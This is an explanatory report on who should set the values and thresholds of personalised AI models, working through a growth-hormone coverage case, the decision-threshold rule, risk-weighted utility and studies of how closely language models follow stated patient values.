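# Who should set the settings of personalised AI models

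## AI settings and the people who can choose them

Large language models are AI systems that produce text, trained on very large collections of writing. After training, the company that made a model, a business that builds it into a service or the person using it can each change what it recommends by giving it instructions, storing information about a user or training it a little further. A model is personalised when such changes make its outputs follow one person's stated or inferred preferences. Most of these adjustments are matters of taste, such as shorter answers. Others can affect whether a patient gets a treatment or whether an insurer pays for it, and people can reasonably disagree about who should make those.

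### The growth-hormone case

*Medical Artificial Intelligence and Human Values* (Yu, Healey and colleagues, 2024), a review article in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, illustrates the disagreement with the case of a 14-year-old boy whose height has always been at the 10th percentile for his age. His growth hormone level peaks at 8 nanograms per millilitre when doctors stimulate its release. He has no known mutation that would explain his height, and his bones are as mature as a 15-year-old's, so there is no sign of delayed growth. Treatment would mean about two years of daily injections. Side effects are rare, but the treatment might not increase his height.

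They gave this record to GPT-4, an OpenAI model, in three separate sessions, with a different role in each. As a paediatric endocrinologist (a specialist in children's hormones), GPT-4 wrote to the insurer and strongly recommended starting treatment as soon as possible. As the insurer's representative, it rejected the request as not medically necessary. As the boy's parents, it wrote him an affectionate letter against the treatment, warning of needless health risks. Writing as the doctor, it interpreted his bone age as a sign that time for treatment was running out; writing as the insurer, it interpreted the same bone age as a sign that he was growing normally.

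The original sessions show only that GPT-4 would write a competent, clinically plausible letter for whoever instructed it, though that is already very useful to a party in a dispute. The prompt for the endocrinologist asked for a request for treatment approval, and the prompt for the parents asked for a letter discouraging the boy, so in both sessions the instructions already contained the verdict. Only the insurer's prompt, which asked for a reply to the physician, left the answer open. Harvard Magazine's *AI is Making Medical Decisions* (2025), reporting a talk by Isaac Kohane, who co-wrote the original article, gave a simpler account in which GPT-4 assessed the case from the doctor's perspective and favoured treatment.

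The case is out of date as a guide to what models can do. GPT-4 is several generations old, and *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) found that newer models decide very consistently when asked again, even on cases that sharply divide physicians. But the disagreement among the boy's doctor, parents and insurer is still relevant, because it never depended on how good the model was.

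This choice does not arise with every patient. Yu and colleagues compare the boy with an 8-year-old below the 3rd percentile, with a hormone peak under 2 and a damaged growth-hormone gene, whose treatment they call uncontroversial. There is room for choice when the evidence does not settle whether to treat. Some apparent evidence also depends on a choice of cutoff. A peak of 8 is low in the United States, where the normal range starts above 10, but normal in the many countries that set the cutoff at 7.

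### What a setting is and where it is stored

Here, a *setting* is any adjustable instruction, weight, threshold or stored profile that changes what a trained model recommends or decides. The *setter* is the person or body that chooses it, whether openly, through inference from behaviour or by leaving the *default* alone. The default is the setting that applies when nobody changes anything.

In the growth-hormone sessions, the setting was a line or two of text at the top of a prompt. Real services have many more places to put one. Nearly all of those in the table below come from *It's (Getting) Personal* (Sampson and Bogen, 2025), a brief for the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American advocacy organisation; the exception, thresholds, comes from clinical practice. The examples in the right-hand column are invented.

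| Where the setting sits | What it contains | How it might look in the boy's case |
|---|---|---|
| User prompt | Whatever the person types with a request | "Answer as a paediatric endocrinologist" |
| Conversation history | Earlier messages, which the software sends again with each new one | The mother's remark that her son hates needles |
| System prompt | Text that accompanies every request, from the developer, the deploying organisation or the user | An insurer's instruction to read its criteria strictly |
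| Account options | Age, language, location, access permissions | The boy's age, which brings simpler wording |
| Long-term memory | Details that the system keeps from one session to the next | A note that the parents avoid elective treatment |
| Retrieval | Documents and records that the system looks up when it answers | The insurer's coverage manual or the hospital's guideline |
| User model | A profile that software infers from behaviour | A guess that the family is cautious |
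| Threshold | A cut-off that turns a score into an action | Approval if the estimated chance of a 2 cm gain exceeds 60% |
| Fine-tuned weights | The model's own numerical parameters after further training | A model trained further on past refusals |

These places differ in who can see what they contain. Someone who types a prompt knows what it says, but a user model may be a long string of numbers, and Sampson and Bogen warn that it can be hard to tell which characteristics it has captured, let alone give users control over them. They also distinguish personalisation started by the user from personalisation started by the platform, and note that the two often overlap, as when a person volunteers a few details and the provider keeps adjusting the service based on what it infers afterwards. These inferences can be crude. *"Personality vs. Personalization" in AI Systems*, from the think tank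 Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), gives the example of a system that assumes a user is poor because of the region they live in. A family could therefore receive advice that depends on a setting none of them chose or could find.

### The candidate setters

The candidates are the *developer*, which trains the model; the *deployer*, the organisation that puts it to use; the *user*; the *regulator*; and the *public*. OpenAI uses "developers" differently, to mean the businesses that build on its models, which this report calls deployers. It ranks its own instructions first, then these businesses' instructions, then users'. All five are already involved in the boy's case.

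OpenAI's choices of training text and human feedback would have shaped GPT-4's default recommendation even if nobody had assigned the model a role. The group giving such feedback can be small. For InstructGPT, an earlier model, OpenAI used about 40 contractors, whom it had screened for sensitivity to the preferences of different demographic groups. Yu and colleagues observe that when so few people give feedback, the question of which values a model contains becomes a question of whose values it contains.

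The deployer in the boy's case would be a clinic or an insurer, and its settings would probably be in the system prompt, the coverage manual or the threshold for approval. Insurers have already begun to automate authorisation decisions, according to Harvard Magazine, and patients and clinicians have sued over it.

The review article names five users who could enter "custom values" into the model: the patient, his parents, the physician, the drug maker and the payer. The published sessions cover three of them. The boy, who would get the injections and might think even a possible 2 cm worth them, received a letter but, oddly, no session of his own.

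Regulators influence the settings less directly. They license drugs and decide what an insurer may leave out of a policy, which narrows the options before anyone opens a chat window. Professional bodies also narrow the options when they set a formula or a cut-off. Until 2021, guidelines recommended adjusting a standard estimate of kidney function according to whether the patient was Black. Major hospitals began to challenge this in 2020, partly because it could delay a patient's eligibility for a transplant, and a national task force later recommended a formula without race. The new formula changed the setting for every patient at once, though it is far simpler than any language model.

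The public mostly takes part without noticing. Researchers survey random samples of the population on questions such as how much time in good health they would trade for a longer time in poor health, and convert the answers into *utilities*, numbers for how much a state of health is worth. An insurer that used these numbers on the boy would be applying strangers' valuations, which might be quite different from his own. OpenAI has tried asking people more directly. Its *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023) offered ten grants of $100,000 for experiments with democratic ways to decide what rules AI systems should follow. *Collective alignment* (2025) reported OpenAI's survey of over 1,000 people worldwide, after which the company changed parts of its Model Spec, the document on how its models should behave, where respondents had disagreed with it.

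### From the average rater to the individual

For some years developers mostly aimed for one set of settings for everybody. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard method, paid raters compare a model's answers and say which they prefer. The developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict those preferences, and then adjusts the language model until its answers score well. Because each answer gets a single score, the method treats disagreement among raters as noise. Gârbacea (2026) gives an example in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*. If 60% of raters like direct answers and 40% want careful caveats, the model learns to be direct, and the 40% get answers that suit them badly.

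The raters were never a cross-section of humanity either. Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023), in *Personalisation within bounds*, pointed to one project in which five contractors supplied half the data and another in which roughly 20 workers supplied 80%, which they called a "tyranny of the crowdworker". They argued that models were already implicitly personalised, but to the wrong people, namely a few raters, mostly in the United States, who followed the companies' guidelines. They expected the next step to be explicit personalisation, in which a model learns from each user's feedback. The model might learn narrow preferences such as length and formality, facts about the user, or the user's values and ideology. OpenAI's *How should AI systems behave* had already set out a similar aim, to let each user customise a model within limits defined by society.

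When Kirk and colleagues wrote, no widely used public chatbot worked this way. Two years later, Sampson and Bogen described ChatGPT and Google's Gemini as keeping details from earlier conversations, with controls for deleting them. The research aim is now called *individual preference alignment*, which means making a model act on one person's preferences instead of an average over many people. Gârbacea argues for it and frames the underlying question as "aligned for whom?"

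The technical literature tends to assume that each user's preferences should determine the settings. For example, *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (2026) works out when a method can succeed, where success includes keeping the total shortfall from the best responses bounded however long the system runs. This depends on whether the users are varied enough for the method to learn every difference in preference that could change which response is best. The mathematics takes each user's preferences as the target and does not cover whether the user was entitled to have them carried out.

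Kirk and colleagues reserve "personalisation" for adapting a model to an individual's feedback, and use "customisation" for adapting it to a domain or a particular body of data. A model that an insurer has trained on its own files would be customised. The distinction makes little difference to the boy, because in either case what happens to him depends partly on preferences that may not be his.

### Settings of style and settings that decide outcomes

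If the parents wanted the letter to their son shorter, less sentimental or in Spanish, hardly anyone outside the family would have grounds to object. Gârbacea lists style, tone, length and format as clearly appropriate to personalise, because their effects fall mainly on the user. A bad choice annoys the user for a while, and the user can change the setting back.

The insurer's refusal has none of these features. It affects a *third party*, someone subject to a setting he did not choose, and he can't reverse it from a menu. Money is at stake as well as height, and the sums grow quickly when one setting governs many cases. Kohane told his audience that a 3% fall in authorisation rates across the whole system could redirect billions of dollars. Users who disagree about tone can each choose their own setting, but a *coverage decision*, an insurer's decision on whether to pay for a treatment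 or claim, can have only one outcome, so somebody's view must prevail over somebody else's. Who should have authority over a setting is therefore a serious question when the setting decides outcomes, and hardly arises when it affects only style.

The line between settings with mainly internal effects and those with external effects is less clear than a list of examples suggests. Gârbacea puts emphasis in the first group, along with style and tone. Yet the growth-hormone letters rely heavily on emphasis, with doctor and insurer stressing different sides of the same bone age. It seems safer to classify a setting by the consequences of the output than by its appearance. Gârbacea also requires behaviour with external effects to stay the same for all users, but someone would still have to choose the uniform rule on growth hormone for boys at the 10th percentile. She accepts a version of this point,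 since she wants transparent deliberation and open challenge to establish the bounds on personalisation.

Deliberation of that kind addresses the *legitimacy* of a decision, meaning whether the person or procedure that made it had the right to make it. This is separate from its *rightness*, meaning whether the decision is correct. If the insurer's letter was right that a peak of 8 is normal by many countries' standards and that the boy would have gained little or nothing, then the refusal was correct, but one could still ask whether a company that saves money by refusing should have been the one to decide. The parents, by contrast, might have every right to decline on their son's behalf but understand the evidence poorly. A more capable model may well improve rightness, but it does little for legitimacy, because it can match someone's preferences exactly when nobody has shown that this person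 was entitled to decide. For any setting that decides an outcome, it is therefore necessary to establish both who should choose it and what gives them the right to.

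## How a setting turns the same facts into a different decision

Two people can agree about the chance that a treatment will work and still disagree about whether to give it, because they value success and failure differently. In decision analysis, which reached medicine in the 1950s, the analyst estimates a probability for each possible outcome, separately assigns each one a utility, and then works out which decision is best. More data can correct a probability, but no trial could show how much an extra 2 cm of height should matter to the boy in the growth-hormone case.

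A setting usually changes the values but not the probabilities, so it can reverse a decision without anyone making a factual mistake. *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (Yamin, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about emergency triage, the sorting of patients by how urgently they need care. A crowded city hospital, a remote clinic, an anxious parent at midnight and a public insurer might each want a different balance between missed emergencies and needless visits, and in the researchers' view no single balance is correct for all of them.

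### The threshold rule

Suppose an insurer must decide whether to pay for further rehabilitation after a stroke, and a model gives a probability *p* that it will help this patient. Let *B* be the net benefit of treating someone who will respond, and *H* the net harm or cost of treating someone who will not. Treatment brings an expected gain of *p* × *B* and an expected loss of (1 − *p*) × *H*, so it is worth giving if

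*p* × *B* ≥ (1 − *p*) × *H*.

Moving the terms in *p* to one side gives *p* × (*H* + *B*) ≥ *H*, and therefore

*p* ≥ *H* / (*H* + *B*).

The right-hand side is the *decision threshold*, the probability above which the system acts. Doctors know the rule from the work of two American physicians, Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) covers the case where a further test is available, which needs two thresholds. The doctor withholds treatment below the lower threshold, treats without testing above the upper one, and orders the test in between.

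Suppose the model gives the stroke patient a 30% chance of success. If the setter counts a successful course as four times as good as a wasted one is bad, then *B* = 4 and *H* = 1. The threshold is 1/5, or 20%, so the insurer approves the care. If the setter weighs the two equally, the threshold is 50%, and the insurer refuses it. The patient, the model and the 30% are the same in both cases. Anyone who sets *B* at more than 7/3 of *H*, or about 2.3 times, should approve the care.

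Only the ratio matters, so *B* and *H* can be in any shared unit, such as dollars or months of good health. The rule is less neutral than it looks, because somebody still has to decide what to include in *H*. An insurer might include the therapist's fee, while the patient, who isn't paying it, might include six weeks of exhausting exercise.

In *The threshold model revisited*, Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018) criticise the original model for leaving out how much a patient minds the harms of treatment compared with the harms of the disease, and add a term for it. The threshold rises in proportion to this term. For example, a patient who minds bleeding from a blood thinner twice as much as the clots it prevents needs to be twice as likely to have the disease before treatment is worthwhile, compared with a patient who minds both equally.

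They also warn against counting the same thing twice. The rule assumes that *p* and the utilities are independent, which is false when doctors define a disease by the event that the treatment should prevent, as with a recurrent clot. The insurer could easily make a similar mistake with rehabilitation. *B* has to be the benefit to a patient who responds. The average improvement among everyone treated already includes the patients who did not benefit, so multiplying it by *p* would count the chance of failure twice. The insurer would then refuse too often while appearing to follow the formula.

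Computer scientists tend to write the rule in terms of the costs of errors. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) gives an example that also starts from a 30% probability. Acting needlessly costs 20 and failing to act when necessary costs 80, so acting has an expected cost of 14 and holding back has an expected cost of 24. The ratio between the two error costs is again 4 to 1, and acting is again the better choice. The model must first state whether either cost is missing, and it may decide only if it has both. This requirement is sensible because a 30% probability alone does not favour either choice.

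### Ratios that nobody has stated

People often ask a model for a recommendation without saying how bad each kind of error would be. Yamin and colleagues inferred how much weight a model implicitly gives one error relative to the other in such cases. They asked it for the probability that a patient needed emergency care and, in a separate query, for a triage recommendation, and compared the two answers over many cases. A model that sends patients to hospital even when it estimates a low probability of an emergency behaves as if missing one were much worse than an unnecessary visit.

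Yamin and colleagues re-examined a test of ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health service for consumers. The service had caught only about 48% of true emergencies, while sending about 10% of the other cases to hospital. The other models they compared caught 94% to 100%, with false-alarm rates of 12% to 28%. Yet all the models, including GPT-5-mini, which reportedly runs the service, were very good at ranking cases by urgency. They therefore attribute most of the difference to unstated priorities rather than poor diagnosis.

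This explanation is persuasive but incomplete, because even at the same false-alarm rate, the service found fewer emergencies than expected from GPT-5-mini's own probability estimates. OpenAI has not disclosed the service's instructions, so nobody outside can rerun it exactly. There is stronger support for the more general finding that the default ratios differed considerably between models, and even for the same model with more or less reasoning. An organisation that keeps the default accepts a ratio without knowing what it is.

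Verbal labels can also hide a ratio. *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (Liu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) points out that a numerically low probability can count as "high" risk when missing the disease would be terrible. Anyone who calls a patient "low risk" has therefore already applied a threshold.

Some settings instead change which probability is compared with the threshold. *Accuracy Is Not Risk* (2026) describes a patient with chest discomfort and an insurer that covers a scan if the risk of death or cardiac arrest within 30 days is at least 2%. Suppose the insurer's system receives probabilities only for the diagnoses coded on the doctor's request, acid reflux and muscle pain. These account for 70% of the probability, and the dangerous possibilities are somewhere in the other 30%. The insurer could refuse the scan even though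 nobody had changed the 2% threshold. Anyone checking a threshold would also have to check what the system compares with it.

### Attitudes to risk

People can agree on how likely each outcome is and how much it is worth, and still choose differently. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024), a report from the think tank Rethink Priorities, gives the example of Nate and Kate, who are each choosing a restaurant. Both value dinner at the fashionable place more than twice as much as dinner at the dull one. Both think they have a 50% chance of getting a table at the fashionable place and are certain of getting one at the dull place. Nate tries the fashionable place, while Kate chooses the dull one.

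Under standard expected utility theory, which averages outcomes' utilities weighted by their probabilities, both of them should choose the fashionable place. Few people are as indifferent to risk as the theory requires. In one set of laboratory studies that Clatterbuck and colleagues cite, between 56% and 81% of participants were risk-averse and only 13% to 29% were risk-neutral.

The philosopher Lara Buchak's *risk-weighted expected utility* makes room for Kate. Rank the outcomes from worst to best. Count the worst as guaranteed, then add each step up to a better outcome, multiplied by a function *r* of the probability of doing at least that well. With only two outcomes this comes to

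worst + *r*(*p*) × (best − worst),

where *p* is the probability of the better one. If *r*(*p*) = *p*, the result is ordinary expected utility. If *r*(*p*) = *p*², good outcomes count for less. A 60% chance of 100, and otherwise nothing, is then worth 0.36 × 100 = 36, so the person prefers a certain 40, although the gamble has an expected value of 60. The same person would turn down a coin toss that wins 200 or loses 100, because −100 + 0.25 × 300 is −25. Powers above 1 make an agent cautious and powers below 1 make it adventurous. (A sentence in the report's appendix has this the wrong way round, though its worked example is right.)

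Economists sometimes include the dislike of risk in the utilities instead. Clatterbuck and colleagues prefer to keep it separate, partly because it helps to know why someone made a choice. For example, a third diner, Tate, avoids the fashionable restaurant because he dislikes the food. He and Kate make the same booking, but only Kate would change her mind if the restaurant started taking reservations.

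For the stroke patient, changing *r* alone reverses the decision. If *B* = 4, *H* = 1 and the chance is still 30%, but *r* squares the probability, treatment is worth −1 + 0.09 × 5 = −0.55. This is less than the zero from doing nothing, so the insurer refuses care that it approved before. Treatment now requires *r*(*p*) ≥ *H* / (*H* + *B*), which raises the minimum probability for treating from 20% to about 45%.

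Caution can also favour treatment. Rehabilitation is a gamble because refusing it leaves the patient where he was. With a possible heart attack, the worst outcome is having one and going untreated, so treatment works more like insurance. Suppose the values are again 4 to 1, and a treated patient who has the disease still ends up worse off than a treated patient who does not. The condition is then *r*(1 − *p*) ≤ *B* / (*H* + *B*), and squaring lowers the threshold from 20% to about 11%. An instruction to "be cautious" could therefore make a system refuse more rehabilitation and approve more heart scans.

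### Whose attitude an AI agent should have

Clatterbuck and colleagues focus mainly on AI agents, which carry out tasks such as investing money with little supervision. An agent will have some attitude to risk whether or not anybody chooses one. In *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, Sun, Min and colleagues (2026) gave six models and 100 people tasks in drone navigation, triage and investment. They measured how dangerous each participant judged a situation to be separately from how the participant then acted. Five of the models ranked in nearly the same order from most cautious to boldest in all three tasks. The sixth, Grok 4, was the boldest with drones and the most cautious in the other two. The models' attitudes also covered a narrower range than the people's, so an unadjusted agent would probably suit some users much better than others.

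Clatterbuck and colleagues consider whether an agent should adopt its user's attitude to risk, and take three possible answers from the philosopher Johanna Thoma's work on deciding for other people. On the *deferential* view, the decider should adopt the other person's attitude to risk. On the *required* view, the decider should follow a standard that doesn't depend on what either of them prefers. On the *permissive* view, the decider may use any reasonable attitude, including their own.

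The choice depends partly on why people care about risk. A financial adviser might stake a cautious client's retirement savings on a wild bet and win. If the client was cautious only to make sure he had enough money, he has lost nothing, which leaves room for an adviser or a machine with better strategies than his. If he also minds having his savings gambled, the adviser has deprived him of something even though the bet paid off, and that favours deferring to him.

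The report develops two designs from these views. A *proxy agent* represents its user and reproduces the user's attitude to risk. An *off-the-shelf tool* comes with an attitude to risk that the developer has set or tightly limited, and users choose among several tools after seeing how each has performed. The model for this is a retirement plan that offers conservative, moderate and aggressive portfolios but no all-share portfolio. Intermediate arrangements include deferring to users' attitudes within limits that rule out reckless ones, or setting a default that the user can partly adjust.

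A developer still needs a default for users whose attitude to risk is unknown. Buchak proposes assuming the most risk-avoidant attitude within reason. She argues that a carpool driver needs everyone's permission to drive with broken seatbelts, but not to arrive late because he was fixing them. Clatterbuck and colleagues reply that this treats exposing people to a loss as worse than depriving them of a possible gain, which already presupposes a strong aversion to risk. Refusing the stroke patient, for example, deprives him of a 30% chance of getting better, even though it looks like the safe choice.

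The paper favours off-the-shelf tools because the available measures of people's attitudes to risk give inconsistent results, some users would choose recklessly, and developers share responsibility for what their agents do. It adds that human professionals are not usually expected to match their clients' attitudes either. OpenAI funded the work, which recommends considerable control for developers, though the arguments can be judged independently of the funding.

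The recommendation is harder to apply to a coverage decision. A menu of risk profiles is attractive because the person who chooses from it has seen the track record and will live with the result. If an insurer picks the profile and a patient goes without rehabilitation, the insurer made the informed choice but the patient bears the risk. The report discusses developers' duties to outsiders, but its argument from informed choice does not extend to those outsiders.

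### Role instructions as hidden weights

A language model told to answer as an insurer's medical reviewer produces a decision without being given *B*, *H* or *r*, by drawing on patterns in its training about how such reviewers write and act. The role therefore works as a set of unstated weights. It can affect how much a recovery counts, whose costs matter, how strong the evidence must be and how much attention the worst case gets.

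*Persona-Conditioned Risk Behavior in Large Language Models* (Dubedy, 2026) shows a model turning a vague phrase in a short persona description into very specific behaviour. Dubedy had GPT-4.1 play a simulated slot machine as a rich, a middle-income or a poor person. The rich persona played an average of 1.1 rounds before stopping, and the poor one 37.4. The poor persona's prompt recommended "calculated risks" but didn't ask for anywhere near that many rounds. The study covers only one model, and it can't show what the word "poor" does by itself because the prompts differed in more than social class. The rich persona started with $10,000 and an instruction to avoid unnecessary risk, while the poor one started with $50.

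*More Than Just Style* (2026) tested prompts that gave models a personality without mentioning variance. It compared "T" with "F", the thinking and feeling preferences of a popular personality typology. In three of four models, T chose options with less variable payoffs more often than F did, although the probabilities and payoffs were identical. In all four, T was also more willing to pick machines with a short track record (84.2% versus 31.3% in Llama 3.2 3B, the smallest model named). The first result looks cautious and the second looks bold, so a single scale from cautious to bold would not describe both. Someone who chose T to get one of these effects would have got the other as well.

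Even a persona that states an attitude to risk may not reproduce the attitude of the person it is meant to represent. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) used a game about a race to develop AI, in which players trade speed against safety. Moving a model from the lowest to the highest risk persona raised its unsafe play by 50.5 to 98.3 percentage points. Among 341 human players, scores on a separate test of risk-taking had almost no relation to how they played. The paper therefore treats a persona as a strong instruction about what to do, not as evidence of a stable preference. If a company measured a customer's appetite for risk and wrote it into a prompt, the model might follow it far more consistently than the customer would.

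A numerical threshold is easier to inspect than a role instruction such as "act as the insurer's reviewer". Anyone who reads "approve at 20%" can work out that, for a risk-neutral setter, a success counts four times as much as a failure, and can then argue that it should count twice as much, or ten times. The role instruction may give no hint of that ratio, even when everyone can read it. Readers still can't tell from the number alone who chose it or what went into *H*.

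A role can also affect the model's factual judgements. In the growth-hormone letters, the doctor and the insurer drew opposite conclusions from the same bone age, so the disagreement about values looked like a disagreement about medicine. One way to detect this effect would be to ask the model for the probability separately under each role and see whether the estimate changes.

Yamin and colleagues' method could also recover a ratio from a role, but it takes many cases. If a risk-neutral reviewer refuses rehabilitation at a 30% chance of success, that shows only that they count a success as less than 7/3 of a failure. Even many cases would not separate a reviewer's values from their caution. A reviewer who weighs success at 4 to 1 but squares the probability of success has a threshold of about 45%, and so makes the same decisions as a risk-neutral reviewer who thinks a recovery is worth only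 about 1.2 times the cost of a failed course.

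## How closely models follow the settings they are given

Choosing a setting gives someone influence only if the model follows it. *Steerability* is how far and how reliably a model's behaviour changes when someone changes a setting. Ordinary software that compares a probability with a threshold applies the threshold exactly, but most settings in a language model are words, and the model may respond to them too weakly, too strongly or in the wrong direction. Researchers measure steerability by changing a setting, keeping the case the same and comparing the outputs. Their results go out of date quickly, so it matters which models they tested.

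### Extreme and moderate settings

In *Classical AI vs. LLMs for Decision-Maker Alignment in Health Insurance Choices*, Mainali, Sureshbabu and colleagues (2025) had three systems choose health insurance for three invented people. Alex avoids risk entirely (a risk tolerance of 0), Brie is in the middle (0.5) and Chad welcomes risk (1). Each question described a household and offered four options. Someone like Chad might accept a high deductible (the amount a patient pays before the insurance starts paying) in return for a lower premium.

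One system, a "classical" AI, searched 5,000 earlier cases for similar ones and picked the option that best fitted the person's number. The other two, GPT-4 and GPT-5, had no earlier cases and worked from a written description of the person. To make these two models' answers more consistent, the researchers sampled five answers with the right person's description and five with the other two people's descriptions, then subtracted the second set of votes from the first. An option chosen four times for Brie and three times for the others would score 1.

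On 1,000 test questions, each asked once for each person, the classical system and GPT-4 both chose the correct option 89.2% of the time, and GPT-5 89.5%. The language models were almost perfect for Alex and Chad but did worse for Brie, for whom the classical system was more accurate. If GPT-5 had made no mistakes for the other two, its overall score would imply about 69% accuracy for Brie.

Mainali and colleagues suspect that the problem arises partly because a moderate attitude to risk is hard to describe without using words that also fit the extremes. The classical system avoids this difficulty because it takes a number, such as 0.5 or 0.6. If they are right, this is a serious limitation, because most people's attitudes are not extreme. However, no real person made any of these choices. The researchers estimated the correct answers with a neural network fitted to artificial data, which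 had only four levels of risk tolerance and none at 0.5. Some of the errors for Brie may therefore reflect mistakes in those estimates, and the classical system had the advantage of learning from cases labelled in the same way.

The problem with Brie does not show in the overall score of about 89%. Chandak, Healey and colleagues (2026) found in *What do LLMs value?* that averages can mislead in diabetes care too. They gave five commercial models summaries of glucose readings from invented patients with type 1 diabetes, asked which of two patients had better control, and turned each model's answers into a ranking. The newer models' rankings were closer than the older ones' to the Glycemia Risk Index, which experts designed around clinicians' views of which glucose levels are worst. But when the researchers varied the readings, they found cases where models weighed mildly low and mildly high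 glucose differently from the index. They tested only the models' defaults, but an average could also mislead someone checking whether a model follows a setting. The model might match a patient's priorities in most cases but miss the trade-off that the patient cares about most.

### Mentioning a patient's values and acting on them

A doctor who consults a model can tell it what the patient wants. *The Value Sensitivity Gap* (Basu, 2026) tested how much this affects the recommendations of GPT-5.2, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. It used a cancer case and a heart case, both based on notes about patients in Medicaid, the American public insurance programme for people on low incomes. Each case included one of 12 statements, for example that quality of life matters more to the patient than length of life, or a note that the patient had stated no preference. The models recommended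 a treatment and rated its aggressiveness from 1 to 5.

Basu's *value sensitivity index* is the change in this rating divided by 4, the largest change possible. It averaged 0.13 for Gemini 3 Pro, 0.16 for GPT-5.2, 0.18 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 0.27 for DeepSeek-R1. These averages correspond to shifts of about 0.5 to 1.1 points on the scale. (The paper also describes the shifts as 3% to 7% of the maximum, but its index values correspond to 13% to 27%.) Eight of the 12 statements should have moved the rating in a predictable direction. DeepSeek-R1's rating moved in that direction every time, GPT-5.2's and Claude 4.5 Sonnet's did so 75% of the time, and Gemini 3 Pro's did so 62.5% of the time. Yet all four models acknowledged the patient's values whenever any were given.

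A patient who reads such an acknowledgement could easily think that their wishes had more effect than they did. A small shift isn't necessarily a mistake, though. The standard treatment may still be best for someone who dislikes side effects, and Basu had no clinicians' judgements of how far each rating should have moved. Basu also relied on the models' own ratings and tested each model only once on each combination. The results are therefore better evidence of a gap between what models write and what they recommend than of which model is the most responsive.

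Rewording the prompt made little difference. Basu tried six changes with GPT-5.2 on the heart case, and none had a statistically significant effect. Asking the model to score each treatment against several criteria raised the share of shifts in the expected direction from 50% to 62.5%, or from four statements out of eight to five. Asking it to disclose its own leanings before and after it read the patient's produced the same increase. Asking it to list the patient's values first slightly reduced the average shift.

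*Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* found a similar gap using 50 ethical dilemmas, such as whether to detain a psychiatric patient who wants to leave. Twelve models, including GPT 5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, decided each case ten times, and 25 American physicians decided each once. The models usually discussed values on both sides, yet their decisions hardly varied between runs. The study measured this with entropy, which is 0 if all the answers agree and 1 if they split evenly. The median was 0 for 11 of the 12 models and 0.855 for the physicians, which corresponds to a split of about 18 to 7.

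This compares repeated answers from one model with answers from 25 different people, and a single physician might be just as consistent if asked ten times. Consistency is also useful because similar patients get the same advice. But one model may advise far more patients than any physician could, and they would all get the same answer to a question on which physicians disagree.

The researchers also tested whether three of the models would change their decisions when the case changed. Rewording the sentences about values altered fewer than 9% of decisions, compared with 3% when they reran the same case. Reversing the values in those sentences altered 23%. The models were clearly responding to more than wording, but about three-quarters of their decisions stayed the same after the reversal. Some should have stayed the same, since a patient's wishes do not always settle what a doctor ought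 to recommend. The paper does not establish whether a user could get a model to adopt a different set of priorities on request.

### Teaching a model by example

A setter who finds it hard to describe their priorities could show the model some past decisions instead. *Systematic Characterization of the Effectiveness of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Kohane, 2024) introduced the *Alignment Compliance Index* (ACI) to measure how well a model responds to attempts to align it, including this kind. In Kohane's test, a doctor has one free appointment tomorrow and must choose between two patients. Kohane, a physician, made the choice for 200 pairs of invented patients. GPT-4o, Gemini Advanced and Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged the same pairs three times without guidance, and three times after reading his decisions on 100 other pairs.

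The index is

ACI = (*C*after − *C*before) + λ × (*P*after − *P*before).

*C* is the model's average agreement with the target, here Kohane's decisions, and *P* is the average agreement between the model's own runs. The weight λ determines how much consistency counts, and Kohane set it to 1. He measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for the agreement expected by chance and negative for less agreement than chance.

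| Model | Agreement with Kohane, before and after | Agreement between runs, before and after | ACI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.17, 0.26 | −0.14, 0.19 | 0.42 |
| Gemini Advanced | 0.23, 0.14 | 0.26, 0.01 | −0.34 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.17, 0.05 | 0.09, −0.16 | −0.37 |

The same 100 examples moved GPT-4o closer to Kohane's decisions and the other two models further away. The table is not much use for comparing the models, because all three are long out of date and the changes in agreement were no bigger than the usual variation between runs. Kohane also warns against ranking the models on so small a sample. But the table does show why a setter should check the effect of examples before relying on them.

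The index can also be misleading, because it adds two quantities that may move in opposite directions. In another test, Kohane told the models to favour the patient who stood to gain more quality-adjusted life years, which are years of life weighted by how healthy they are. GPT-4o got the highest score in the study, 1.07, because its three runs had become identical, even though its agreement with Kohane fell from 0.17 to 0.09.

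A score of zero can also mean two different things. On an easier set of 20 pairs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0 because it already agreed with Kohane perfectly. He then changed the target so that anyone with eye pain came first. Claude's agreement was 0.31 both before and after it saw examples of the new rule, so it scored 0 again, this time because the examples had not helped. The examples had helped GPT-4o under the old rule, but it got worse under the new one. A hospital using the index would benefit from looking at *C* and *P* separately and repeating the test whenever its priorities changed.

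### Limits set in training

A business that deploys a commercial model can write the model's instructions but usually can't change its training. Taejin Park of the Bank for International Settlements argues in *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) that this limits the recommendations the business can get. Park defines the *behavioural feasible set* as the range of recommendations a model can realistically produce after the developer has trained it towards values such as safety and honesty.

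In Park's formal version, the starting point is how often the model recommends each option when the prompt is neutral. The feasible set contains every pattern of recommendations within a certain distance of that baseline. The measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard way to compare two probability distributions. If there are two options and the model recommends one of them with probability *p*, the distance to an even split is

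½ × ln[1 / (4*p*(1 − *p*))].

The more firmly a model favours an option, the further a deployer has to move it to reverse the recommendation. This distance is 0.51 if *p*, the probability the model gives the option, is 90%, 1.61 if it is 99% and 2.76 if it is 99.9%. Prompts can move the model only as far as its training allows.

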